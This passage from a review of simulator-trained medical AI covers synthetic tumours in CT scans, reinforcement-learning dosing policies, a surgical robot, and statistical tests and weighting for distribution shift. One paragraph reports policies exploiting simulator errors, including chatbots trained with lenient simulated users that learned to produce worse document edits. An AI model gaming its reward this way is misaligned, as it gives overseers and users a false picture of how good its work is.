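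Przedborski and colleagues also used the simulator to design a treatment. In one simulation, about 70% of 200 non-responders became responders after receiving the immune protein IL-12, then a drug that blocks IL-6, and then nivolumab. The best schedule started IL-12 ten and a half days before nivolumab. The cultures had lasted only three days, so their data could not be used to check whether the equations hold over the longer schedule. The researchers did not test the combination in tissue or in patients.

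In *An agent-based learning model integrating sex differences in renal cell carcinoma*, Merelli, Taha and colleagues (2026) simulated individual cancer and immune cells. They tuned the simulator to the survival of even fewer patients, seven people with kidney cancer, and had no separate test group. Tuning lowered the average squared error by about 17%, but the simulator's predictions still did not separate the survivors from the patients who had died. It predicted death in 80% to 100% of its runs for the three survivors and in 40% to 100% for the four patients who had died. Merelli and colleagues call the work exploratory and ask for larger groups.

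### Artificial tumours in real scans

Radiologists usually have to outline many tumours by hand to train a segmentation model, which marks the parts of a scan that are tumour. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* by adding artificial tumours to 116 CT scans of healthy livers. Their program chooses a place away from the larger blood vessels, distorts an ellipsoid to make an irregular shape, fills it with a grainy texture darker than the liver and blurs the edge.

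They compared the resulting model with one trained on 101 scans of real tumours that experts had outlined. They tested both on real tumours from LiTS, a public collection of about 200 scans, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted volume + true volume)

The model trained on artificial tumours had a Dice score of 59.8%, and the one trained on real tumours scored 57.5%. A Dice score of 60% means that, if the predicted and true tumours have the same volume, they share 60% of it. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the models performed about equally well. A model trained on artificial tumours made by an earlier method scored only 32.8%.

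Other comparisons have been less favourable. In *FreeTumor* (2024), 900 scans with real tumours gave better results than 10,000 with artificial ones. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation* (2026) tested the same idea on tiny bleeds in the brain rather than cancer, comparing 75 scans containing artificial bleeds with 78 containing real ones. The table also includes *Synthetic Tumors Make AI Segment Tumors Better* (2022), a forerunner of the liver study.

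| Study | Measure on real scans | Artificial only | Real only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Tumors Make AI Segment Tumors Better* | Dice | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Dice | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| *FreeTumor* | Dice | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation* | Share of bleeds found | 74.9% | 85.4% |

The liver study and *FreeTumor* may have reached different results because their real training sets differed in size. Artificial tumours may be as useful as 101 real scans but not as useful as 900. The two studies also used different methods, so this is only a guess.

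### Why transfer can be easier in imaging

In the immunotherapy simulator, equations calculate the label from the inputs, so any error in the equations makes the label wrong. In the liver study, the program first chooses the label, meaning which points will be tumour, and then paints those points, so the label is correct by construction. The program can still get the tumour's appearance wrong, as well as how often each size, shape and position occurs.

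These errors are mostly covariate shift if an expert could trace the outline from the image alone, because an image then has the same correct outline whether its tumour is real or artificial. The rest of the scan is real, which limits the shift to the tumour and its edge. Such a model is also relatively easy to test, since radiologists can outline tumours on existing scans without waiting months for an outcome.

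Hu and colleagues measured how much appearance matters by removing parts of their program. With the full program, the model's Dice score was 55.1%. Without the irregular shapes and blurred edges, it fell to 43.9%. Without very small tumours, it fell only to 52.6%, but the share of small real tumours that the model found dropped from 61.8% to 33.4%. Small tumours matter most because they are often early ones, and as with dalbavancin, the failure on these cases was hard to see from the overall score.

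The artificial tumours did not have to fool every expert. In a test of telling them from real ones, a doctor with 15 years' experience was unsure about 19 of 50 scans and judged 71% of the rest correctly. A doctor with six years' experience was right 26.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues trained the model without some steps in the program that only made the tumours more convincing for this test.

Concept shift is still possible. If a program adds cancers but never harmless cysts, a model may learn that every dark spot in the liver is a tumour, even though the same dark spot in a real patient is sometimes a cyst. A tumour's outline, which serves as its label, is also wrong if the program fails to paint anything that looks like a tumour inside it. *FreeTumor* addresses this by using a segmentation model to filter out poor examples, although that model learned from real tumours.

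### Combining artificial and real tumours

Much recent work adds artificial tumours to real ones instead of replacing the real ones. *MATS* (2026), for instance, uses equal numbers of each. In *Scaling Tumor Segmentation*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 3,000 scans of pancreatic tumours that experts had outlined. With real data alone, performance stopped improving after about 1,500 scans. They report that adding artificial tumours brought a model to the same level with 500 real scans, which would save experts from outlining tumours in 1,000 more.

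The benefit is less certain when there are very few real scans. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) started with four scans of kidney tumours. Adding artificial tumours generated in two dimensions lowered the Dice score from 84.4% to 77.4%. Tumours generated in three dimensions did not significantly change the score but cut the false-positive rate from 16.4% to about 2–3%. The choice of the four real scans mattered more than the type of artificial tumour. With one type, the score ranged from 73% to 92% depending on the scans chosen.

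Lei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on real patients in *A synthetic data-enabled artificial intelligence system for pan-tumour CT screening and diagnosis*. They trained a model called PASTA on 30,000 artificial CT cases, including benign lesions such as cysts, and then trained it further on real scans. They tested how well it detected liver, pancreatic and kidney cancer on 3,864 real scans, 1,001 of which showed cancer. Its probability of ranking a scan with cancer above one without was between 0.96 and 0.99, higher than that of the same model trained without the artificial cases.

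Lei and colleagues also asked four radiologists to read 1,080 other scans under time pressure, some with the model's help and some without. They found 93% of pancreatic tumours with help and 61% without. However, all the scans in these two tests came from the Chinese hospital that also supplied the healthy scans and example tumours for the simulator. Different scanners and patients at another hospital could make its scans differ from the training data in ways that neither test covered.

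## Treatment policies learned in a simulator

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing treatments step by step. Today's dose helps to determine tomorrow's blood test, so a policy affects its own future inputs, unlike a model that finds tumours on CT scans. Developers often train policies on virtual patients because learning by trial and error on real ones would be dangerous.

### How a policy learns

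Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trying actions and rewarding good results. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. For an antibiotic that patients receive in cycles, its parts could be:

- the state, s, which is what the doctor knows now, such as kidney function and the latest drug concentration
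- the action, a, which is the next dose
- the transition, P(s′|s, a), which is the probability of each possible next state after that dose
- the reward, R(s, a), which is a score for the step, such as 1 for adequate exposure and 0 otherwise
- the policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of choosing each dose in each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole treatment, sometimes with less weight on later ones. The learning algorithm tries doses on virtual patients and adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

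Lin and Sun treat the simulator and reality as two environments with the same states and actions but different transitions or rewards. Here X is the state and the chosen dose, and Y is what happens next, so an error in the simulator's transitions is concept shift.

### How a wrong transition changes later inputs

Some antibiotics can damage the kidneys. Suppose that everyone in the kidney example starts treatment with normal function, and that the policy gives a high dose for as long as function stays normal. In the simulator, 5% of these patients develop reduced function in each cycle. In reality, 15% do, and nobody recovers. After six cycles, the share with reduced function is

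- simulator: 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%
- reality: 1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

The two groups were identical on the first day, so the covariate shift in later states comes from concept shift in the transitions. Reweighting the virtual patients by their starting characteristics would not help, because those already match. The size of the covariate shift also depends on the policy, since a more cautious one would damage fewer kidneys. Developers therefore have to measure the shift again whenever they change the policy.

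The policy has had less training on patients with reduced kidney function, and perhaps almost none on the rarest states, such as kidney failure. If it chooses a bad dose for one of these patients, the patient's next state may be even further from its training data, a problem known as compounding error.

### A bound on the difference in return

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much compounding error can matter. They study chatbots that learn from simulated users, but the result applies to any policy with a fixed number of steps, H:

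|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) δ_i, summed over i = 0 to H − 1

J is the average return, and R_max is the largest absolute value of a single reward. To get the transition error, δ_i, we sum the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state, then average that sum over the states and actions that the policy produces in reality. If the simulator puts the probability of a complication at 10% and the true probability is 12.5%, the error is 0.05, with 0.025 from the complication and 0.025 from its absence.

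The proof compares a real and a simulated group of patients that start out the same. At step i, the difference between them grows by at most δ_i. That increase can persist until treatment ends, so it counts once for each remaining step, which gives early errors the most weight.

If the maximum reward is 1 and the error is 0.05 at every step, the bound over six treatment cycles is 0.05 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.05, out of a maximum return of 6. Over twelve cycles it is 0.05 × 78 = 3.9 out of 12, so doubling the length of treatment almost quadruples the bound.

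The bound is a worst case. Suppose the simulator leaves out a permanent complication that develops in 2.5% of healthy patients per cycle, and that a patient earns 1 for each cycle completed without it and 0 afterwards. The simulator predicts a return of 6 and the true average is 5.50, so the gap is 0.50, about half the bound. The bound also allows for negative rewards. If each cycle with the complication earned −1 instead of 0, the gap would be 1.01, close to the bound.

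Most simulator errors do less damage than a permanent complication. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the gap between simulated and real performance as a sum of one-step errors along the real course of events, each measured by its effect on expected future reward. Confusing two states with equally good prospects therefore adds nothing to this gap. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the classic version of this result with a bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error.

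Developers cannot measure δ_i before the policy treats real patients, because δ_i is an average over the states that the policy reaches in reality.

Training can also lead a policy to exploit the simulator's mistakes. It reinforces actions that earn high rewards, and some actions earn them only because the simulator is wrong. In the chatbot study, training with a basic simulated user lowered the score for document editing from 32.2 to 26.1. The researchers attribute this to simulated users accepting bad work too readily. The same training method raised accuracy in mathematics from 82.3% to 89.3%. The final test also used simulated users.

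### A simulated trial of a bladder cancer drug

Erdafitinib blocks FGFR, a family of proteins that can drive tumour growth. Doctors adjust the dose according to blood phosphate levels, which reflect both the drug's effect and its toxicity. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten et al., 2026) cites a simulated trial in which reinforcement learning beat the standard dose-adjustment rules by more than 10% on measures of efficacy and safety.

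All 141 patients in the trial were virtual, created from published equations. Each had a personal policy, trained by trying plausible dose changes on a simulation of that patient. The same equations were used to train the policies and produce the results, so the transition error was zero by design. The 10% improvement shows what better dosing could achieve if the equations were right and the doctor already knew how each patient would respond. Real doctors don't know this at the start of treatment, and the standard rules don't depend on it.

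According to UroToday's *BCANTT 2025* (2025), a conference report, researchers in a related project used reinforcement learning to choose the order of drugs for advanced bladder cancer, and nearly doubled the time before the disease progressed compared with standard schedules. They went beyond the simulator by checking the approach against data from xenografts, which are usually human tumours growing in mice, but they did not test it in patients. Knapen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is prominent in research on cancer dosing, but they find little evidence so far that AI methods of this kind are useful in clinical practice.

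### Warfarin and the states that training missed

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Doctors monitor its effect with the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* (Augustin, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) tested a warfarin policy on a different simulator from the one used to train it, which is a better test than the one used for the erdafitinib policies.

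A detailed simulator with 53 components, including warfarin, vitamin K and clotting factors, stood in for the real world. The researchers used it to generate data like those from ordinary clinical trials, fitted a simpler model to the data and trained the policy on that model. They then tested the policy in the detailed simulator on 1,000 new virtual patients, treating them for 19 days with a target INR of 2.5. They compared the policy with a neural network that set one fixed dose from a patient's age and genes, and with a method that used the simpler model directly, refitting it to each patient's readings as they came in.

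| | Fixed dose | Reinforcement learning | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the target range on the last day | 47.0% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Median time in range | 45% | 68% | 74% |
| Patients with an INR above 4 on the last day | 149 | 32 | 0 |
| Highest INR on the last day | 7.51 | 29.03 | 3.90 |

The learned policy worked fairly well for most patients but disastrously for a few. Augustin and colleagues examined its choices for two types of patient and found that it raised the dose to 5 mg once the INR passed about 4.3 for one type and 5 for the other, when it should have cut the dose. A larger dose pushes the INR up further, which leads to another large dose. The policy had never learned how to handle very high INRs because they were rare in training, but patients who responded to warfarin more strongly than expected reached those levels.

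The wrong equations cannot be the whole explanation, because the refitted model used the same simple equations and kept the INR at or below 4.91. It overshot the target range at some point in more patients than the learned policy did (96% versus 65%), but only mildly. Its equations imply that more warfarin means a higher INR, even at levels absent from the data, whereas a neural network learns this relationship only if it is present in the training data.

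The policy also received only the latest INR, although warfarin can take up to 10 days to have its full effect. Two patients with the same INR could have readings moving in opposite directions because of last week's doses, which makes those doses an unrecorded variable. Augustin and colleagues point to another warfarin policy that improved when it also received older readings.

The researchers left safety rules out of this final test to expose weaknesses, so the INR of 29 does not predict what would happen in a hospital. Any doctor would have stopped the drug long before the INR got that high. The researchers did not test any of the three methods on patients.

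### A surgical robot in simulation and in reality

Unlike the dosing studies, work in robotics has directly compared several designs in simulation and in reality. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor, the tool that holds tissue open during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. The policy learned by imitating 1,500 simulated demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but its errors can still compound because each movement determines the next state.

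The researchers tested eight designs in 50 simulated positions and 50 real ones. The real tests used a model of an abdomen, not patients. A trial counted as "grasped" if the retractor stayed in the gripper, and as "held" if the tissue also stayed open as the surgeon had left it.

| Design | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, real robot | Held, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without random loss of camera input in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |
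| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smooth motion | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without the angle of the retractor's shaft | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| With half the grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |

The mask blanks out everything in the camera image except the retractor. Removing the mask lowered the success rate from 94% to 88% in simulation, a difference of three trials that could easily be chance. On the real robot, success fell from 90% to 22%. A policy can rely on the simulated background and still succeed in tests with similar backgrounds, but a real operating area looks different. Masking removes much of this covariate shift. It probably does little harm, because the background contains little information about where to grip.

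Choosing the design with the best simulated score would have worked reasonably well here, since it was only 2 percentage points below the best real result in grasping and 10 below in holding. The rest of the simulated ranking was nearly useless for predicting real performance. The third-best and worst designs in simulation swapped places on the robot, and the correlation between simulated and real grasp rates across the eight designs was only about 0.3. A developer might have dropped the mask to simplify the system because the design without it scored 88% in simulation, but that design failed almost four times in five on the robot.

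A simulated score can therefore show that a design can learn the task, but small differences between scores are a poor reason to prefer one design to another. Fifty real trials per design were enough to show that the mask was important. Where real trials are impossible, a second simulator with different assumptions is a weaker substitute, as in the warfarin study.

The recovery demonstrations were meant to reduce compounding error. Wang and colleagues interrupted successful demonstrations, moved the arm off course at random and recorded a new path to the retractor. Adding these cases raised the robot's success rate at holding the tissue open in real trials from 34% to 78%. Starting some virtual patients with a very high INR might have helped the warfarin policy in a similar way. Such cases train a policy on rare states, but they don't correct wrong transitions, as calibrating the simulator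 or randomising its settings is meant to do.

### Judging a policy from patient records

There is no equivalent of the model abdomen for a dosing policy. Researchers often turn instead to the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, and estimate what would have happened under the policy. One method gives each patient a weight:

weight = product over all decisions of π(a|s) / π_doctor(a|s)

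Importance weighting, when applied to treatment choices, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. Suppose the policy always picks a dose that doctors choose 20% of the time. After six decisions, only 0.2⁶ of patients, or 1 in 15,625, have received the whole recommended course. A database of 10,000 patients would probably contain no such patient. If doctors chose the policy's dose 90% of the time, 53% of patients would have received the full course, but the policy would then hardly differ from existing practice.

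The problem can be severe even with two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies that choose drugs to prevent clots at two points after a stroke, in the acute phase and at discharge. The registry data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 0.21% of that, so the weighted estimate was about as precise as one from 94 equally weighted patients.

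Treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, requires many more decisions. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) consider a choice every four hours among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They warn that a policy that maximises estimated benefit tends to choose "precisely the treatments the records cannot verify". If doctors rarely gave a treatment to similar patients, its estimated benefit is mostly extrapolation, and the treatments whose benefits are most overestimated look best to such a policy.

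Their solution keeps the policy close to doctors' decisions. A language model trained to imitate those decisions proposes treatments, and a second model picks the proposal with the best predicted outcome. For past patients who were not in the training data, they estimate that the policy's return would be 0.214 higher on their reward scale than the return from the doctors' own decisions (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). They have not tested the policy on new patients, and keeping it close to doctors' decisions limits how much it could improve on those decisions.

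*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates sepsis treatment policies using both patient records and a simulator. The simulator was trained on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals and predicts how a patient will develop under different treatments. One policy, also called EHR-MPC, tries out treatments in the simulator and picks the best. The other uses conventional reinforcement learning. When the goal was to reduce deaths, EHR-MPC gave more steroids, a major treatment, than the doctors had, while the conventional policy gave fewer. Yet the performance estimates from records were similar for both policies, with overlapping confidence intervals, so they did not show which was better.

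EHR-MPC clearly did best in the simulator, but it had used the simulator to choose its treatments. To make the test fairer, Pickard and colleagues planned with an early version of the simulator and scored the results with a later one. EHR-MPC still did well. This doesn't establish their conclusion that it isn't merely exploiting a shared model, because both versions learned from the same records and could share the same mistakes about what treatments do. In one check, the predicted risk of death fell from 38% with one simulated steroid dose to 12% with twenty. Trials suggest that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis, but an effect this large is hard to believe. Pickard and colleagues warn that predictions may be unreliable for treatments that are rare in the records.

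Estimates from patient records can be wrong even when the records contain enough similar patients. Rhee also fitted a model to predict the long-term reward under each policy, which avoids multiplying weights. With this method, the learned policy appeared to outperform doctors by a small but statistically significant 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), on a scale where the full range of disability is worth about 1. But the reward depended on disability three months after the stroke. Patients who arrive in worse condition tend to end up more disabled whatever treatment they receive, and doctors also treat them differently. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes expected from each patient's condition before treatment, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

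## Detecting and correcting a difference in inputs

The warfarin policy failed at INR levels that were rare in its training data. When a model makes only one prediction per patient, developers can look for similar gaps in the training data before anyone uses the model. They can do this without any data on outcomes, by comparing the simulated inputs with a hospital's existing records of age, weight and kidney function.

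### Comparing one input at a time

The simplest check compares each input separately. For a numerical input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes every possible cut-off and calculates the share of virtual patients and the share of real patients at or below it. The largest difference between the two shares is called D. Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, gives the threshold above which chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

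D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

Here n is the number of virtual patients, m the number of real ones, and 1.36 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The dalbavancin study had 9,800 virtual patients and 31 real ones in Limoges, so the threshold is 0.24. Half of the real patients were 78 or younger, compared with more than three-quarters of the virtual ones. D for age is therefore above 0.25, so the test would have detected the shift.

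Simulating more patients would hardly make the test more sensitive. The threshold would still be 0.24 with a million virtual patients, whereas 100 real patients would lower it to 0.14. A simulator whose inputs are quite wrong could still pass this test against a few dozen real patients.

Testing many inputs also increases the risk of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With five inputs, a 5% level becomes 1% for each test, and the threshold in the dalbavancin example rises to 0.29.

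### Comparing combinations of inputs

Checking each input separately can't detect a missing correlation, such as the one between weight and creatinine clearance in the daptomycin simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are heavy and half have high clearance, both in the simulator and in reality. Separate checks would show no difference, even if heavy patients usually have high clearance in reality but not in the simulator.

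| Combination | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Light, low clearance | 25% | 40% |
| Light, high clearance | 25% | 10% |
| Heavy, low clearance | 25% | 10% |
| Heavy, high clearance | 25% | 40% |

Each input has the same distribution in the virtual and real patients, so testing the inputs separately would not reveal a difference, however much data there was. But half of the virtual patients are light with high clearance or heavy with low clearance, compared with a fifth of the real ones.

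Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patients. It uses a measure of how similar two patients are:

MMD² = average similarity of two virtual patients + average similarity of two real patients − 2 × average similarity of a virtual and a real patient

If the two populations are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. In the example, let the similarity be 1 for two patients with the same combination and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² is 0.25 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09. For numerical inputs, researchers often use a similarity that is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as the patients become more different. To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffle the labels "virtual" and "real" many times and recalculate MMD each time. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

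Another approach is to train a classifier to tell virtual patients from real ones and test it on patients it has not seen. If the inputs have the same distribution and the two groups are the same size, no classifier can be right more than half the time, except by luck. In the example, the best rule classifies light patients with high clearance and heavy patients with low clearance as virtual, and everyone else as real. It is right for 50% of the virtual patients and 80% of the real ones, or 65% overall. The classifier has to be flexible enough to learn this rule. A basic logistic regression would do no better than guessing, because it adds up separate effects of weight and clearance.

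### Which tests work best

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, using pictures of digits and everyday objects. They altered the sets of pictures, for instance by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some from one category, and counted how often each method detected the change.

| Method | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
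| Separate tests on the raw inputs | 3% | 36% | 54% |
| MMD on the raw inputs | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| Classifier trained to tell the two sets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% |
| Separate tests on the outputs of an already trained model | 19% | 47% | 70% |

In the method that performed best overall, Rabanser and colleagues passed the pictures through a model already trained to recognise their contents and tested whether its output probabilities had changed, rather than testing the pictures directly. Developers of a dosing model could do the same by comparing its predicted exposures for virtual and real patients. This takes little computation, but it cannot detect a change in an input that the model does not use, even one that it should have used.

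Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD, a joint test. But their alterations probably changed many individual inputs, whereas a simulator that ignores correlations may change few of them, so it is safer to use both separate tests and a joint test on simulated patients.

Wong describes another joint test, the least-squares density difference, which estimates the difference between the two probability densities directly and uses the same shuffling procedure to judge whether that difference is significant.

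### Harmless differences and undetected ones

A statistically significant difference in inputs does not necessarily affect predictions. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the change, but the model was just as accurate. They also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (P = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this difference also appeared to be harmless.

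One suggested way to find out whether a shift matters is to use the classifier that separates the two datasets to pick the cases that look least like the training data, and then obtain correct labels for them. In experiments, this required labels for only about one case in a hundred or a thousand. For a drug-dosing model, it would mean measuring exposure in the real patients who least resemble the virtual ones.

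Tests on inputs also cannot detect concept shift. In the kidney example, they would give the same result whether 10% or 40% of real patients with reduced function were underexposed.

### Weighting virtual patients

If only the inputs differ, developers can correct the difference by giving more weight to virtual patients of the kinds that are common in reality. The importance weight is

w(x) = P_real(x) / P_sim(x)

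With r(x) as the average loss for patients with inputs x, the risk in the real population becomes

R_real(f) = Σ P_real(x) r_real(x) = Σ P_sim(x) w(x) r_real(x) = Σ P_sim(x) w(x) r_sim(x)

The second expression follows from multiplying and dividing by P_sim(x), which is possible only if the simulator can produce every kind of real patient. The last expression replaces the real loss with the simulated loss, which assumes pure covariate shift. Developers can then train a model on virtual patients by minimising the weighted average of its losses.

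In the kidney example, 20% of virtual patients and 70% of real ones have reduced function. The weight is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for reduced function and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for normal function. The corrected rate of underexposure is

0.8 × 0.375 × 50% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 10% = 15% + 7% = 22%

This is the true rate if the simulator's equations are right.

With many inputs, estimating P_real(x) and P_sim(x) separately is difficult, but the classifier that tells virtual patients from real ones can supply their ratio. If p(x) is its estimated probability that a patient with inputs x is real, then

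w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (number of virtual patients / number of real patients)

Suppose the classifier learns from 1,000 virtual and 1,000 real patients. Among those with reduced function, 700 are real and 200 are virtual, so the odds of being real are 3.5. Among those with normal function, 300 are real and 800 are virtual, so their odds are 0.375. If there were only 100 real patients, the odds for reduced function would be 70 to 200, or 0.35, and multiplying by 1,000 / 100 would restore the weight of 3.5.

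### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few virtual patients count for a lot. The effective sample size, which was only about 94 in the stroke study, measures this loss:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

So 1,000 weighted virtual patients give about as much precision as 390 drawn from the target population. This is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights, while the true precision also depends on the outcome.

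Simulating more patients can make up for that loss, but not for a shortage of real patients. If the 70% came from a sample of 30 people, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 86%. The corrected rate of underexposure could then be from about 15% to 29%, however many virtual patients there were.

Developers can limit extreme weights at the price of some bias. One method replaces w(x) with the relative weight

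P_real(x) / (α P_real(x) + (1 − α) P_sim(x))

which can never exceed 1/α. With α set to 0.1, the weights in the kidney example become 2.8 and 0.4. The effective sample size rises to about 457, but the corrected rate is 24.5% instead of 22%.

### Patients outside the simulator's support

If the simulator produced no patients with reduced function, their weight would be 0.7 / 0, which is undefined. Weighting would leave the estimate at 50%, the rate for normal function. Weighting would also work poorly if the simulator produced very few patients with reduced function. If only 1% of virtual patients had reduced function, each of those patients would have a weight of 70, and 1,000 virtual patients would have an effective sample size of about 20.

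If a classifier separates virtual from real patients almost perfectly, this suggests that the two groups barely overlap and that there are too few comparable patients for weighting to work well.

Outside the support, predictions depend on the type of model. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) point out that linear models continue their trend, while tree-based models predict a constant value beyond the range of the training data. They regard the constant as more conservative, but it is not always safe for dosing. Suppose a tree-based model for the drug whose true clearance is 0.30 + 0.006 × creatinine clearance is trained only on virtual patients with a creatinine clearance of at least 30. For a patient at 10 on a daily dose of 500 mg, it would predict roughly the AUC of a patient at 30, about 1,040 mg·h/L.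 The true AUC would be about 1,390, so a doctor relying on the model might give too much.

The simplest response is to withhold predictions for such patients until someone has extended the simulator or collected real data on them.

### Evidence on weighting

Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested weighting on real intensive-care records from 1,431 patients with sepsis and 1,600 without. Their models used six vital signs to detect sepsis. To create a covariate shift, they divided the patients into two groups by blood pressure, then trained the models on one group and tested them on the other. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

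| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| Weights from the odds of a logistic regression | 0.680 | 0.782 | 0.711 |
| Weights that make MMD small | 0.684 | 0.791 | 0.706 |
| Relative weights | 0.707 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| Trained on both groups | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.802 |

Weighting helped a little in every case. At best, it recovered 29% of what logistic regression had lost because of the shift. The gains for the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network were within the uncertainty of the estimates. Weighting could also make the predicted probabilities worse. For the neural network, two weighting methods raised the average squared error of these probabilities from 0.210 to about 0.235.

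Switching to a more flexible model helped more than weighting. The random forest without weights did better than logistic regression with any of the weights. Gao and colleagues suggest that simple models benefit most from weighting because they are more often misspecified, like the model in the kidney example that made the same prediction for everyone. The test was also hard for weighting because blood pressure determined the groups, so they probably overlapped very little.

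*Covariate shift*, an online tutorial, shows the advantage of a flexible model in another set of sepsis records. Most of the training patients had spent time on a ward before intensive care, while most of the target patients went there directly. Sepsis is especially common among people admitted directly, but a linear model could learn only a steady rise in risk with time on the ward. Its ranking score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A flexible model's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, even without weights, because the training data included some direct admissions from which it could learn.

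### Weights in deep networks

Another problem is that importance weights can stop having any effect on very flexible models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as another. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after enough training most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

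Importance weighting can have little effect on the decision boundary a large network learns, because the network can classify every training case correctly. Many boundaries achieve this, and training with the usual loss functions tends towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, which is the same whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

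Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the influence of the importance weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But that influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, and it is unclear how strong to make it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a different loss function, which falls more slowly as a correct prediction becomes more confident. With this loss, the importance weights still affect the model even when it fits every training case.

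The problem should be less serious when outcomes are partly random and many patients share the same inputs. In the kidney example, no network could classify every virtual patient correctly, because patients with the same kidney function have different outcomes. But with a dozen numerical inputs, every virtual patient is unique, and a large network could memorise them all.

### Matching patients across hospitals and years

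Other methods train a network to summarise patients from different places or periods in a similar way, instead of weighting them. Their results in real hospitals have mostly been disappointing.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained networks on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2016. The networks predicted four outcomes, including death and sepsis, for patients from 2017 to 2019. Some methods also used the inputs of up to 1,500 of the newer patients, without their outcomes. Some of these methods did slightly better than ordinary training and others did slightly worse. Networks trained on the newer patients' outcomes had ranking scores up to 0.071 higher than networks trained in the ordinary way on the older records. Perhaps changes in medical practice had altered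 the outcomes themselves, which matching inputs cannot correct. The researchers did not test importance weighting.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternative methods. One test used the eICU database, which covers more than 200 US hospitals, to predict deaths in a region left out of training. None of the seven methods did better than ordinary training, but this is weak evidence against them because there was no loss to repair. Ordinary training scored 0.879 in the new region, and a model that had also trained on patients from that region scored 0.878. The study's chest X-ray results are more informative. At a hospital outside the United States, a model trained on US images scored 0.862 and one trained on the hospital's own images scored 0.894. None of the seven methods consistently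 reduced that gap.

Londschien and colleagues had more success with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Their method penalises a model whose predictions are consistently too high in some databases and too low in others. It improved predictions in new databases, especially those least like the training data. The method requires outcomes from several sources, which simulators can supply. For instance, the nine published daptomycin models could replace the nine databases. A model trained this way would be less sensitive to differences between simulators, though it could still learn an error they all share.

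### Drawing new virtual patients

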